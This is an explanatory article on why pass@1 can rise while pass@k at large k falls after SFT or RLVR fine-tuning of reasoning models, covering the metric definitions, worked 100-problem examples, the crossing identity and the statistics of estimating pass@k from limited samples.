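# Why pass@1 can hide regressions that pass@k at large k reveals in fine-tuned reasoning models

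## What do pass@1 and pass@k measure?

Pass@1 and pass@k measure how well a language model solves problems whose solutions a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding exercises. Pass@1 is the probability that one solution sampled from the model is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independently sampled solutions is correct, averaged over the same problems. Developers use both to judge fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, especially when it produces reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Fine-tuning usually raises pass@1, but in some models it also lowers pass@k at large k, meaning that the model solves fewer of the problems over many attempts than it did before fine-tuning.

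### A success rate for every problem

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same problem can therefore diverge after a few words and end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. For a given model, prompt and sampling settings, each problem has a success rate p, the chance that one sampled solution is correct.

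Success rates within a single test differ widely. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, printed three exercises from their Python test HumanEval together with the success rates of Codex, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. Codex succeeded with probability 0.9 when it had to add one to every number in a list, 0.17 when it had to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 when it had to decode a text whose characters had been cycled in groups of three. A test set is in effect a distribution of such rates. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, treats it formally as one, with each problem a random draw from a population and each draw bringing its own p. The two scores are then averages over that distribution:

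pass@1 = mean of p

pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For k = 1, this is p. If a test consisted of only the three Codex exercises, the scores would be as follows.

| Exercise | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
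| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Decode the cycled text | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Most of the increase in pass@k between 10 and 100 attempts comes from the exercise that Codex solves once in two hundred tries. The table also shows that pass@k can't be calculated from pass@1 alone. A test on which every problem had p = 0.36 would have the same pass@1 but a pass@10 of about 0.99.

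Pass@k at large k separates low success rates that look almost the same under pass@1. A single attempt almost always fails whether p is 0.01 or 0.0001. In Yang's example, a problem with p = 0.01 has about a 0.92 probability of being solved at least once in 256 attempts. With p = 0.0001, the probability is about 0.025.

Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples per problem. Chen and colleagues supplied an unbiased formula for this estimate. The result also depends on the sampling settings. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one of the 100 samples has to be correct.

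### Neighbouring scores, and the need for a checker

Several other scores look like pass@1 or pass@k but measure something else. Greedy accuracy comes from a single run in which the model takes the most likely token at every step, so a problem with p = 0.4 may be scored either right or wrong. Avg@k is the share of correct solutions among k samples. Its expected value is p for any k, and extra samples only make it less noisy. Avg@64 therefore estimates pass@1, even though it uses the same 64 samples as pass@64.

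Majority voting submits the most common final answer among the samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% at pass@1 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and 86.7% with voting. But voting helps only where the correct answer is the most common one. If p is 0.01 and a particular wrong answer appears in half the samples, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong, while pass@k approaches 1.

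Best-of-k selection uses a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions, and submits the solution with the highest score. Here too, a correct solution counts only if the method selects it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared pass@k, which it calls coverage, with the accuracy of such selection methods. The study drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Pass@k rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

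Pass@k avoids this limit because it assumes a perfect selector. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle with access to the tests. Measuring it therefore requires checking whether each sample is correct, and with hundreds of samples per problem, a program has to do the checking: unit tests for code, a proof checker for formal mathematics, or a comparison with the known answer for ordinary mathematics.

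The practical value of a high pass@k depends on whether a checker is available outside the test. A programmer with a test suite can run 250 candidate patches and keep the one that passes. Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, from 15.9% to 56% this way. A student with a homework problem has no answer key, so pass@k is only an upper bound on how well any method of selecting an answer could do. A checker that compares final answers also accepts lucky guesses that follow faulty reasoning.

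### How SFT and RLVR change a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written solutions to problems, which may come from people or from other models. For each token of a solution, training adjusts the weights (the model's numerical parameters) to raise the probability that the model assigns to that token, given everything before it. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used 50,000 such solutions for mathematics. In this plain form of SFT, the model makes no attempts of its own during training, so the wrong answers it would have produced are never penalised.

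In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples solutions to a training problem, a program checks them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make correct solutions more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and replaced the reward model of earlier reinforcement learning with a verification function. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and any other answer 0, less a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on a problem equals p, so apart from such penalties RLVR maximises pass@1 on its training problems. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) likewise observe in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that reinforcement learning that rewards each sample separately favours the quality of individual samples over the variety of the set.

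*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. For each problem, the current model generates a group of solutions, 64 in DeepSeekMath and 16 in the later DeepSeek-R1. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of wrong solutions less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the group gives the update no direction. DeepSeekMath took its rewards from a trained reward model, while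 DeepSeek-R1 used fixed rules for mathematics and code that check the final answer or run the program against test cases.

Developers often chain these methods. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RLVR. "Base model" therefore means the model just before the fine-tuning under study, even if that model had already been fine-tuned. Developers save the weights at intervals during a training run, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. *Tulu 3* evaluated a checkpoint every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that did best on its development tests, so a released model may not be the last checkpoint from its training run.

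### From program synthesis to reasoning models

The metric began in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translates pseudocode into C++ and measured its "success rate at B", the fraction of tasks for which it found an acceptable program within B trials. A trial was one compilation and one run against the public test cases. The system tried candidate programs from most to least probable rather than sampling them independently, and the better versions used compiler errors to skip unpromising candidates. The best version solved 44.7% of the tasks within 100 trials, compared with about a quarter for the single most probable translation.

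Chen and colleagues adopted the idea for Codex, using independent samples instead of a ranked search. They credited Kulal and colleagues, though some later work, such as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), traces pass@k to Chen and colleagues' HumanEval test. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues justified the many attempts by arguing that repeated sampling roughly imitates how people program, through repeated tries and bug fixes.

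These studies treated a high pass@k as a sign of how much more a model could do with more attempts. *DeepSeekMath* instead used pass@k on two mathematics tests to compare its model before and after reinforcement learning. Training improved majority voting but not pass@k. The paper inferred that training had made correct answers more dominant among the samples without improving the model's fundamental capabilities.

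Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) based their study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, on that inference. They applied pass@k to mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and stated that their purpose was to find which problems a model can solve at all, not how useful it is in practice. In their conference slides, they describe avg@k as a measure of average capability and pass@k as a measure of the boundary of capability. Their best-known result is that pass@1 rose during RLVR training while pass@256 fell. Since 2025, researchers have usually computed pass@k at large k to measure this boundary, though they dispute whether it does so.

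### What counts as a regression

Yang compares a fine-tuned model with its base model using the difference curve D(k), which is the fine-tuned model's pass@k minus the base model's pass@k on the same problems. A regression here means that D(k) is negative at large k, roughly 64 to several thousand attempts per problem. If D(1) is positive, pass@1 does not reveal this regression, and D(k) changes sign at some k in between, called a crossing.

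A large-k loss occurs on the same problems where pass@1 has improved, whereas forgetting, in the usual sense, affects other tasks. When Huang and colleagues used SFT to train all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, its mathematics score rose from 35.3% to 50.6%, but its score on general tasks fell from 47.0% to 34.2%. A second test with one attempt per question is enough to reveal this drop.

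Degradation along the training path is a fall in large-k pass@k from one checkpoint to the next. It does not imply a large-k loss, since a checkpoint can score below an earlier one and still beat the base model. Huang and colleagues saw such a fall when they extended GRPO training from 200 to 500 steps. With all weights trainable, average pass@1 over three mathematics tests rose from 47.6% to 48.9%, while average pass@64 dropped from 78.6% to 73.6%. The five-point drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a net loss of three problems on AIME 2024 and two on AMC23, a similar competition set of 40. The largest test, with 500 problems, showed almost no change.

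The path can also consist of mixtures of the base weights W₀ and the fine-tuned weights W\* instead of saved checkpoints. Huang and colleagues computed these mixtures as W(α) = W₀ + α(W\* − W₀), so α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. They tried this on a 500-step GRPO run with LoRA, which trains a small addition to frozen weights. Pass@64 was 73.8% at α = 1 and 75.3% at α = 0.3.

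Overshoot means training past the point where large-k pass@k was highest. Huang and colleagues use the word mainly for SFT runs that end beyond the best balance between the target task and general ability, and they extend it to pass@64 after long GRPO runs. Extrapolating the weights beyond the trained checkpoint (α > 1) can also overshoot. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolated along a straight line from the weights at steps 0 and 300 of an RLVR run. Performance on AIME 2024 improved up to a projected step of about 900, then declined. This would be overshoot as defined here if large-k pass@k rose and fell in the same way.

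## How can pass@1 rise while pass@k at large k falls?

Pass@1 and pass@k are both calculated from a model's success rate on each problem. Pass@1 counts a change in that rate equally whether the problem is easy or hard, while pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on problems with success rates close to zero. If fine-tuning raises the success rate on most problems but lowers it to zero on a few of the hardest, pass@1 rises and pass@k at large k falls.

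### An example with 100 problems

Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model solves 40 with p = 0.8, 40 with p = 0.2 and 20 with p = 0.02. Fine-tuning raises p to 0.98 in the first group and to 0.5 in the second. Of the 20 hard problems, 14 rise to 0.05 and 6 fall to 0. The last two columns show how many percentage points each group adds to or takes from the scores.

| Problems | p before | p after | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@256 |
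|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.98 | +7.20 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +12.00 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.42 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.12 | −5.97 |
| All 100 | | | +19.50 | −5.89 |

Pass@1 rises from 40.4% to 59.9%, while pass@256 falls from 99.9% to 94.0%. The six lost problems barely affect pass@1, because the base model solved each in only 2% of attempts. But it had a 0.994 probability of solving each within 256 attempts, so losing each one lowers pass@256 by almost a full point. The 80 easier problems account for nearly all of the gain in pass@1 but add nothing to pass@256, because the base model already solved practically all of them within 256 attempts.

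| k | Base model | Fine-tuned model | D(k), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 59.9% | +19.5 |
| 4 | 65.1% | 80.1% | +15.0 |
| 16 | 84.4% | 87.8% | +3.4 |
| 64 | 94.5% | 93.5% | −1.0 |
| 256 | 99.9% | 94.0% | −5.9 |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 94.0% | −6.0 |

The base model overtakes the fine-tuned model at k = 53. Beyond that point the fine-tuned model can gain little, because its zero chance of solving six of the problems caps its pass@k at 94%. If that chance were 0.0001 per attempt instead of zero, the base model would still overtake it at k = 53, and the fine-tuned model's pass@256 would be 94.2%. Its deficit would eventually shrink, but only over tens of thousands of attempts.

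Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same kind of explanation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, using theoretical curves for a test of two problems. They infer that the RLVR models with falling pass@k had become polarised, meaning that training had pushed some success rates towards 1 and lowered others. Only the lowered success rates matter for a loss at large k. In the example, the move from 0.8 to 0.98 has no effect on pass@256.

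### How much each problem counts

The weights follow from the formula for a single problem. Its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and differentiating with respect to p gives

sensitivity = k(1 − p)^(k−1).

This is the rate at which the problem's pass@k changes with p. For k = 1 the rate is 1 at every p, so raising p from 0.02 to 0.05 adds as much to pass@1 as raising it from 0.90 to 0.93. For k > 1 the rate is k at p = 0 and falls as p rises, very steeply if k is large.

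| p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 256 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 9.9 | 198 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.1 | 19.7 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.3 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

The sensitivity of pass@256 to p drops below 1 at about p = 0.0215. A small gain in p therefore raises pass@256 less than pass@1 on problems above that threshold, and more on problems below it. In general, the threshold is near p = ln(k)/k, so it moves towards zero as k grows.

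Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, apply the same derivative to the small groups of solutions that RLVR samples during training. If one of eight solutions is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, so further progress on the problem can raise pass@1 a great deal but pass@256 hardly at all. They conclude that once a problem has a single observed success, its pass@256 can no longer improve. This is slightly too strong, because eight samples give only a coarse estimate of the success rate. A problem with p = 0.01 has an 8% chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight, yet its pass@256 is 0.92 and can still improve.

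The difference in weights can also hurt pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs a toy case with an easy problem, which has a success rate of about 0.86, and a hard one, which has a success rate of about 0.10. The model represents the two almost identically, but an update that helps one hurts the other. Training that maximises pass@10 gives the hard problem a weight of about 3.88 and the easy one a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A single training step then raises pass@10 and lowers pass@1.

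### What the distribution of success rates determines

Adding up the sensitivity from 0 to p gives back the pass@k of a single problem:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − u)^(k−1) du.

Here u runs over all success rates up to p. When one averages over a whole test, a given u therefore counts only for the problems whose success rate is above it. Let F_P(u) be the share of problems with a success rate of at most u before training, and F_Q(u) the same share after training. The base model's pass@k is then the integral of k(1 − u)^(k−1) × (1 − F_P(u)) from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuned model's has F_Q in place of F_P. Subtracting the first from the second gives the identity that Yang uses:

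D(k) = k ∫₀¹ (1 − u)^(k−1) (F_P(u) − F_Q(u)) du.

Where F_P(u) − F_Q(u) is positive, fewer problems lie at or below u after training than before, which is an improvement. D(k) is a weighted average of these differences. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) identifies the weights as the Beta(1, k) distribution, which is uniform for k = 1 and concentrates near u = 0 as k grows. At k = 256, half of the weight lies below u = 0.0027 and 95% below u = 0.012.

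In the 100-problem example, the difference is nonzero in only four ranges.

| Range of u | F_P − F_Q | Weight at k = 1 | Weight at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.994 |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | +0.14 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.40 | 0.30 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 to 0.98 | +0.40 | 0.18 | 0.000 |

The weighted sum of the differences is +0.195 at k = 1 and −0.059 at k = 256, as before. Neither distribution changes with k. D(k) changes sign because almost all of the weight moves into the lowest range, the only one where the fine-tuned model is worse.

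The identity also implies that the two pass@k curves cross at most once if, as in the example, F_P − F_Q is negative below some point u₁ and positive or zero above it. Dividing D(k)/k by (1 − u₁)^(k−1) doesn't change its sign, and it replaces the factor (1 − u)^(k−1) in the integral with ((1 − u)/(1 − u₁))^(k−1). The ratio (1 − u)/(1 − u₁) is greater than 1 below u₁ and less than 1 above it, so as k increases, the negative part of the integral grows in magnitude and the positive part shrinks. Once the total is negative, it therefore stays negative for all larger k.

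Yang extends the result to any number of sign changes. If F_P − F_Q changes sign r times, D(k) changes sign at most r times. Increasing k shifts the weight steadily towards the hardest problems, so D(k) can switch sign only when the weight moves from a region where one model is better to one where the other is, and each such move happens only once. The proof removes one sign change at a time using Rolle's theorem (between two zeros of a smooth function, its slope must be zero somewhere). *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) independently proves the same bound and constructs cases with exactly one to six crossings, so no lower general limit is possible.

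D(k) can change sign more than once only if gains and losses are unevenly mixed across problems. For example, if 85 problems improve from 0.5 to 0.7, ten fall from 0.05 to 0.002, and five rise from 0 to 0.001, the fine-tuned model leads by 16.5 points at k = 1, trails by about 8 at k = 64 and leads again by about 5 at k = 4,096. A loss at one large k therefore doesn't guarantee a loss at every larger k. As k grows, D(k) approaches F_P(0) − F_Q(0), the share of problems that the base model can never solve minus the share that the fine-tuned model can never solve. If both shares are zero, D(k) approaches zero, and its sign at very large k depends on which model has more problems with extremely small success rates.

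### When equally hard problems fare differently

In the first example, the mean success rate on the 20 hard problems rose from 0.02 to 0.035, yet pass@256 on these problems fell from 99.4% to 70.0%. The base model overtakes the fine-tuned model at large k entirely because outcomes within this hard group were unequal. If all 20 problems had moved to 0.035, pass@1 on the full test would still have been 59.9%, but pass@256 would have been almost 100%. The base model would never have overtaken the fine-tuned model, because every problem would have improved.

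Jensen's inequality gives the general rule. For k of 2 or more, the function 1 − (1 − q)^k is concave: it rises steeply near q = 0 and then flattens. With such a function, a problem that ends above the group's average gains less than an equally distant problem below it loses. Write P for a problem's success rate before training and Q for its rate afterwards. Then, averaging over the problems that started at the same rate p,

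E[1 − (1 − Q)^k | P = p] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[Q | P = p])^k.

The left side is the group's actual pass@k after training, and the right side is what pass@k would be if every problem had the group's average success rate. They are equal only if every problem ends at the same rate or k = 1. Pass@1 therefore measures only the average change, not how the change varies across problems.

The usual explanation of a crossing is that training raises success rates on easier problems and lowers them on harder ones. This treats a problem's success rate after training as a function of its rate before. Suppose the function has a single break-even point p\*, where training leaves the rate unchanged, and rates that start above or below p\* stay there. Then D(k), the difference in pass@k between the two models, can change sign only once. With further assumptions about the distribution of hard problems, Yang shows that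 the base model overtakes the trained one at a k of roughly the order of 1/p\*.

But problems that the base model solves equally often can have very different success rates after training. Yang compared ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR, with its base model. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sampling chance doesn't explain the gap, because when Yang split ProRL's attempts into halves, the first problem had 53 and 52 successes out of 64, and the second had zero in both. Across 20 datasets, Yang's tests rejected every version of the single-function account that they covered.

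To measure how much this spread contributes to a crossing, Yang fitted a joint distribution of success rates before and after training, and replaced the varied outcomes at each base rate with their average. For ProRL, this removed the crossing and changed D(128) from −2.1 points to +0.6. For DeepScaleR, another RLVR model trained from the same base, the crossing moved from k = 23 to k = 51 and D(128) rose from −2.0 points to −0.5. In the fitted model, unequal outcomes account for all of ProRL's loss at k = 128 and about three quarters of DeepScaleR's.

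Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, apply Jensen's inequality to a whole test instead of a group of equally hard problems. For k of 2 or more, they show that

pass@k ≤ 1 − ((1 − pass@1)² + Var(p))^(k/2),

where Var(p) is the variance of the success rates. At a given pass@1, a larger variance lowers this ceiling. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with SFT on grade-school mathematics and sampled 100 solutions per test problem. As training continued, the success rates gathered near 0 and 1. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

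Dang and colleagues found the same divergence in a linear classifier trained to choose between two answers, with its answers sampled from its predicted probabilities. Once the classifier had separated the training examples, further training increased its weights. That pushed the probability of a correct answer on each test example towards 0 or 1, and pass@k fell while pass@1 improved. The divergence can therefore occur without reinforcement learning or a chain of reasoning.

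However, variance alone is a poor guide to pass@k at large k. In the 100-problem example, variance rises from 0.109 to 0.126, as Dang and colleagues' explanation would suggest. But the improvement in pass@1 more than offsets this, so the ceiling goes up at every k while actual pass@256 goes down. Pass@256 depends on how many problems have success rates very close to zero, and that number can differ between two distributions with the same mean and variance.

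### When no crossing follows

If no problem's success rate falls, D(k) can't be negative at any k. It also can't be negative if, at every threshold u, the fine-tuned model has at least as many problems with success rates above u as the base model does. Statisticians call this weaker condition first-order stochastic dominance. It makes F_P − F_Q nonnegative everywhere, so the integral can't be negative.

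Individual problems may still get worse under this condition. Suppose that one problem's solve rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02 while another's rises from 0.02 to 0.3. The test still has one problem at 0.02, and its other problem is now at 0.3 instead of 0.2. Pass@k is therefore higher at every k, even though the model has become ten times less likely to solve the first problem. Similarly, in Yang's measurements, AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 128, although it never solved 14 problems that the base model had solved at least once.

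Two distributions can also cross without their pass@k curves crossing. If a base model solves half of the problems with p = 0.9 and never solves the other half, and fine-tuning brings p to 0.5 on all of them, the fine-tuned model leads at every k even though it solves half of the problems less reliably than before. Dragoi and colleagues make the general point that a lead at every threshold implies a lead at every k, but the converse doesn't hold.

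Liu's theory gives conditions under which the pass@k curves from before and after training must cross. It treats a model as a weighted mixture of solution strategies shared between problems, and RLVR as a process that moves weight towards the strategies with the highest average success. Suppose that strategy A works only on 90% of the problems and strategy B only on the other 10%, and that each has a 50% chance of solving a problem it works on. If training moves A's weight from 0.9 to 0.999, pass@1 rises from 41.0% to 45.0%. But the model's success rate per attempt on B's problems falls from 5% to 0.05%, so pass@256 drops from almost 100% to 91.2%.

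Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate of at least one problem. For a crossing, the loss must also reach the hardest problems. In Liu's simulations, a crossing appeared in all 400 cases in which only strategies with below-average success could solve the hardest problem, and in none of the 400 in which a strong strategy could solve it too. The paper's subtitle, which links every pass@1 gain to a pass@k loss, is therefore broader than its theorem. If each problem had its own separate set of strategies, the idealised training process would never lower any success rate.

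The theory also holds each strategy's ability fixed, so training can redistribute weight but can't make a strategy better. Wang and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model, a problem with five independent steps has a success rate equal to the product of the five step rates. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with p = 0.0024 and has a 46% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. Raising each step to 0.7 brings p to 0.168 and makes success within 256 attempts almost certain. Training that improves shared steps can therefore raise pass@1 and large-k pass@k together. Because large-k pass@k can either rise or fall when pass@1 rises, only measurements can show which happened in a given training run.

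The pass@k curves can also cross without a meaningful loss at large k. Suppose fine-tuning raises the per-sample success rate from 0.45 to 0.50 on 90 problems and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.10 on ten others. The hardest problems have become harder, so the base model must eventually overtake the fine-tuned one, which happens at k = 6. The base model's lead never exceeds 1.2 percentage points, and it shrinks to about 0.01 points by k = 64 because both models then solve nearly every problem.

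## How is pass@k estimated from a limited number of samples?

To estimate pass@k, evaluators draw n samples for each problem and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k samples, chosen from those n, that contain at least one correct answer. This estimate is unbiased for every k up to n. For larger k, evaluators must make an assumption about problems with very low success rates, and that assumption can determine whether a fine-tuned model appears better or worse than its base model.

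### Averaging over subsets

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts and an evaluator wants pass@3. The ten attempts form 120 different groups of three. The eight wrong attempts form 56 of these groups, so the other 64 contain at least one correct answer, and the estimate is 64/120 = 0.533. In general,

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is greater than a. The score for a whole test is the average of these estimates over its problems.

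Walder and Karkhanis use the same counting argument to prove that the formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true pass@k. Any group of k samples chosen without looking at the results is a set of k independent attempts, so it contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the groups leaves this expected value unchanged. The groups overlap, which makes their outcomes correlated, but correlation affects only the spread of the average.

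The binomial coefficients get very large (C(4096, 2048) has more than 1,200 digits), so programs instead compute the ratio as a product of c factors, (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, the factors are 1 − 3/9 and 1 − 3/10, and their product is 0.467.

### The bias of the plug-in formula

A simpler method replaces p with the observed success rate c/n, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For 2 correct answers in 10 and k = 3, the result is 0.488 instead of 0.533. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains the difference for the probability that all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one. The simpler method is equivalent to drawing k results from the n observed ones with replacement, so the same result can be drawn more than once, and a repeated result is not a new attempt.

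The plug-in formula 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the observed success rate, underestimates pass@k on average. The formula is concave in q, so by Jensen's inequality random errors in q lower the average estimate. The bias is greatest when k is close to the number of samples n and successes are rare. With n = k = 256 and one success, the plug-in formula gives 0.63 and the unbiased estimator gives 1.

In that single case, the plug-in estimate could be closer to the true value. If p is 1/256, the true pass@256 is 0.63. But a model with that success rate fails all 256 attempts 37% of the time, and then both estimates are 0. Over many repetitions, the plug-in estimates average about 0.47 and the unbiased ones 0.63.

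The bias can also distort a comparison between models, because it affects whichever model has low success rates on more problems. In the earlier 100-problem example, the true difference D(256) was −5.9 points, but with 256 samples per problem the plug-in formula would give −5.2 on average.

### Why k = n gives a noisy estimate

When k equals n, there is only one group of k samples, so each problem's estimate is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, as Yang notes. The test score is the share of problems that the model solved at least once. On a test of 30 problems, a single lucky answer to an otherwise unsolved problem adds 3.3 percentage points.

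With more than k samples, the estimate for a problem can fall between 0 and 1. One success in n samples gives an estimate of k/n, which is 1 when n = k and 0.5 when n = 2k. The table shows the effect for k = 128 on a problem with p = 1/128, whose true pass@128 is 0.63.

| Samples n | Estimate for c = 1 | Estimate for c = 2 | Estimate for c = 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
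| 256 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 512 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The standard deviations come from an exact formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive by comparing two randomly chosen groups of k samples. If the groups share r samples, the chance that both contain only wrong answers is (1 − p)^(2k−r). Averaging over the possible overlaps gives

variance = Σ_r P(overlap = r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)].

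When n = k, the two groups are identical and the variance is at its largest. More samples reduce the typical overlap.

For n much larger than k, Walder and Karkhanis approximate the estimator's variance as k²p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n. This is the variance of the observed success rate, p(1 − p)/n, multiplied by the square of the sensitivity k(1 − p)^(k−1) from the previous section. It is highest at p = 1/(2k), so most of the noise in pass@128 comes from problems that the model solves about once in a few hundred attempts. The approximation is too low when k is close to n. For the table's first row, it gives a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.48.

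A rule of thumb is to draw at least twice as many samples as the largest k of interest. In the table, increasing n from 128 to 256 cuts the variance by 62%. Averaging pass@128 over two separate batches of 128 would cut it by only 50%, because that uses just two of the possible groups of 128.

On a 30-problem test where five problems have p = 1/128 and the outcomes of the rest are practically certain, the standard error of pass@128 falls from 3.6 points at n = k to 2.2 at n = 2k. It continues to fall with more samples, reaching 1.5 points at n = 4k. These figures cover only the randomness of sampling on a fixed set of problems. More samples can't remove the uncertainty about how the model would do on other problems.

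### What repeated failure leaves open

When every sample for a problem is wrong, the estimated pass@k is 0 for every k up to n. The estimated standard error is also 0 if an evaluator puts the observed rate c/n into the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the true success rate may still be above zero.

A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. After 256 failures, the limit is 0.0116, so pass@1024 could be anywhere from 0, if p is zero, to 0.99999, if p is at the limit.

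| Failures without a success | Upper limit for p | Upper limit for pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.023 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.012 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 | 0.95 |
| 4,096 | 0.0007 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.26 |

Bringing the upper limit for pass@1024 down to 0.05 would take about 60,000 failures in a row. Even with 1 correct answer in 256 samples, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.0001 to 0.022, so pass@1024 could be anywhere from 0.10 to almost 1.

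Walder and Karkhanis conclude that an unbiased estimator of pass@k exists only if n is at least k. An estimator assigns a number to each possible count c. Its expected value is the sum of these numbers weighted by the binomial probabilities of the counts, which is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Pass@k is a polynomial in p of degree k, so the two cannot be equal for every p when n is less than k. With one sample, for example, the expected value of any estimator is a straight line in p, but pass@2 is the curve 2p − p².

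Testing more problems with one sample each doesn't solve this either, because even a million problems would only let us estimate pass@1, which is compatible with many values of pass@2.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove the general version in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If the problems are random draws from a population, n samples per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of the success rate p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ). Pass@k for k > n also depends on higher moments. Except in special cases, distributions that fit the same counts equally well can therefore imply different values of pass@k.

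To test how much a small number of samples matters in practice, one analysis used the public data from *Large Language Monkeys*, which has 10,000 samples for each problem. It treated the observed success rates as the true ones and calculated which values of pass@1000 would be compatible with 16 or 64 samples per problem.

| Test and model | Pass@1000 | Compatible range, n = 16 | Compatible range, n = 64 |
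|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5–100.0% | 96.8–96.9% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests (competitive programming), Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

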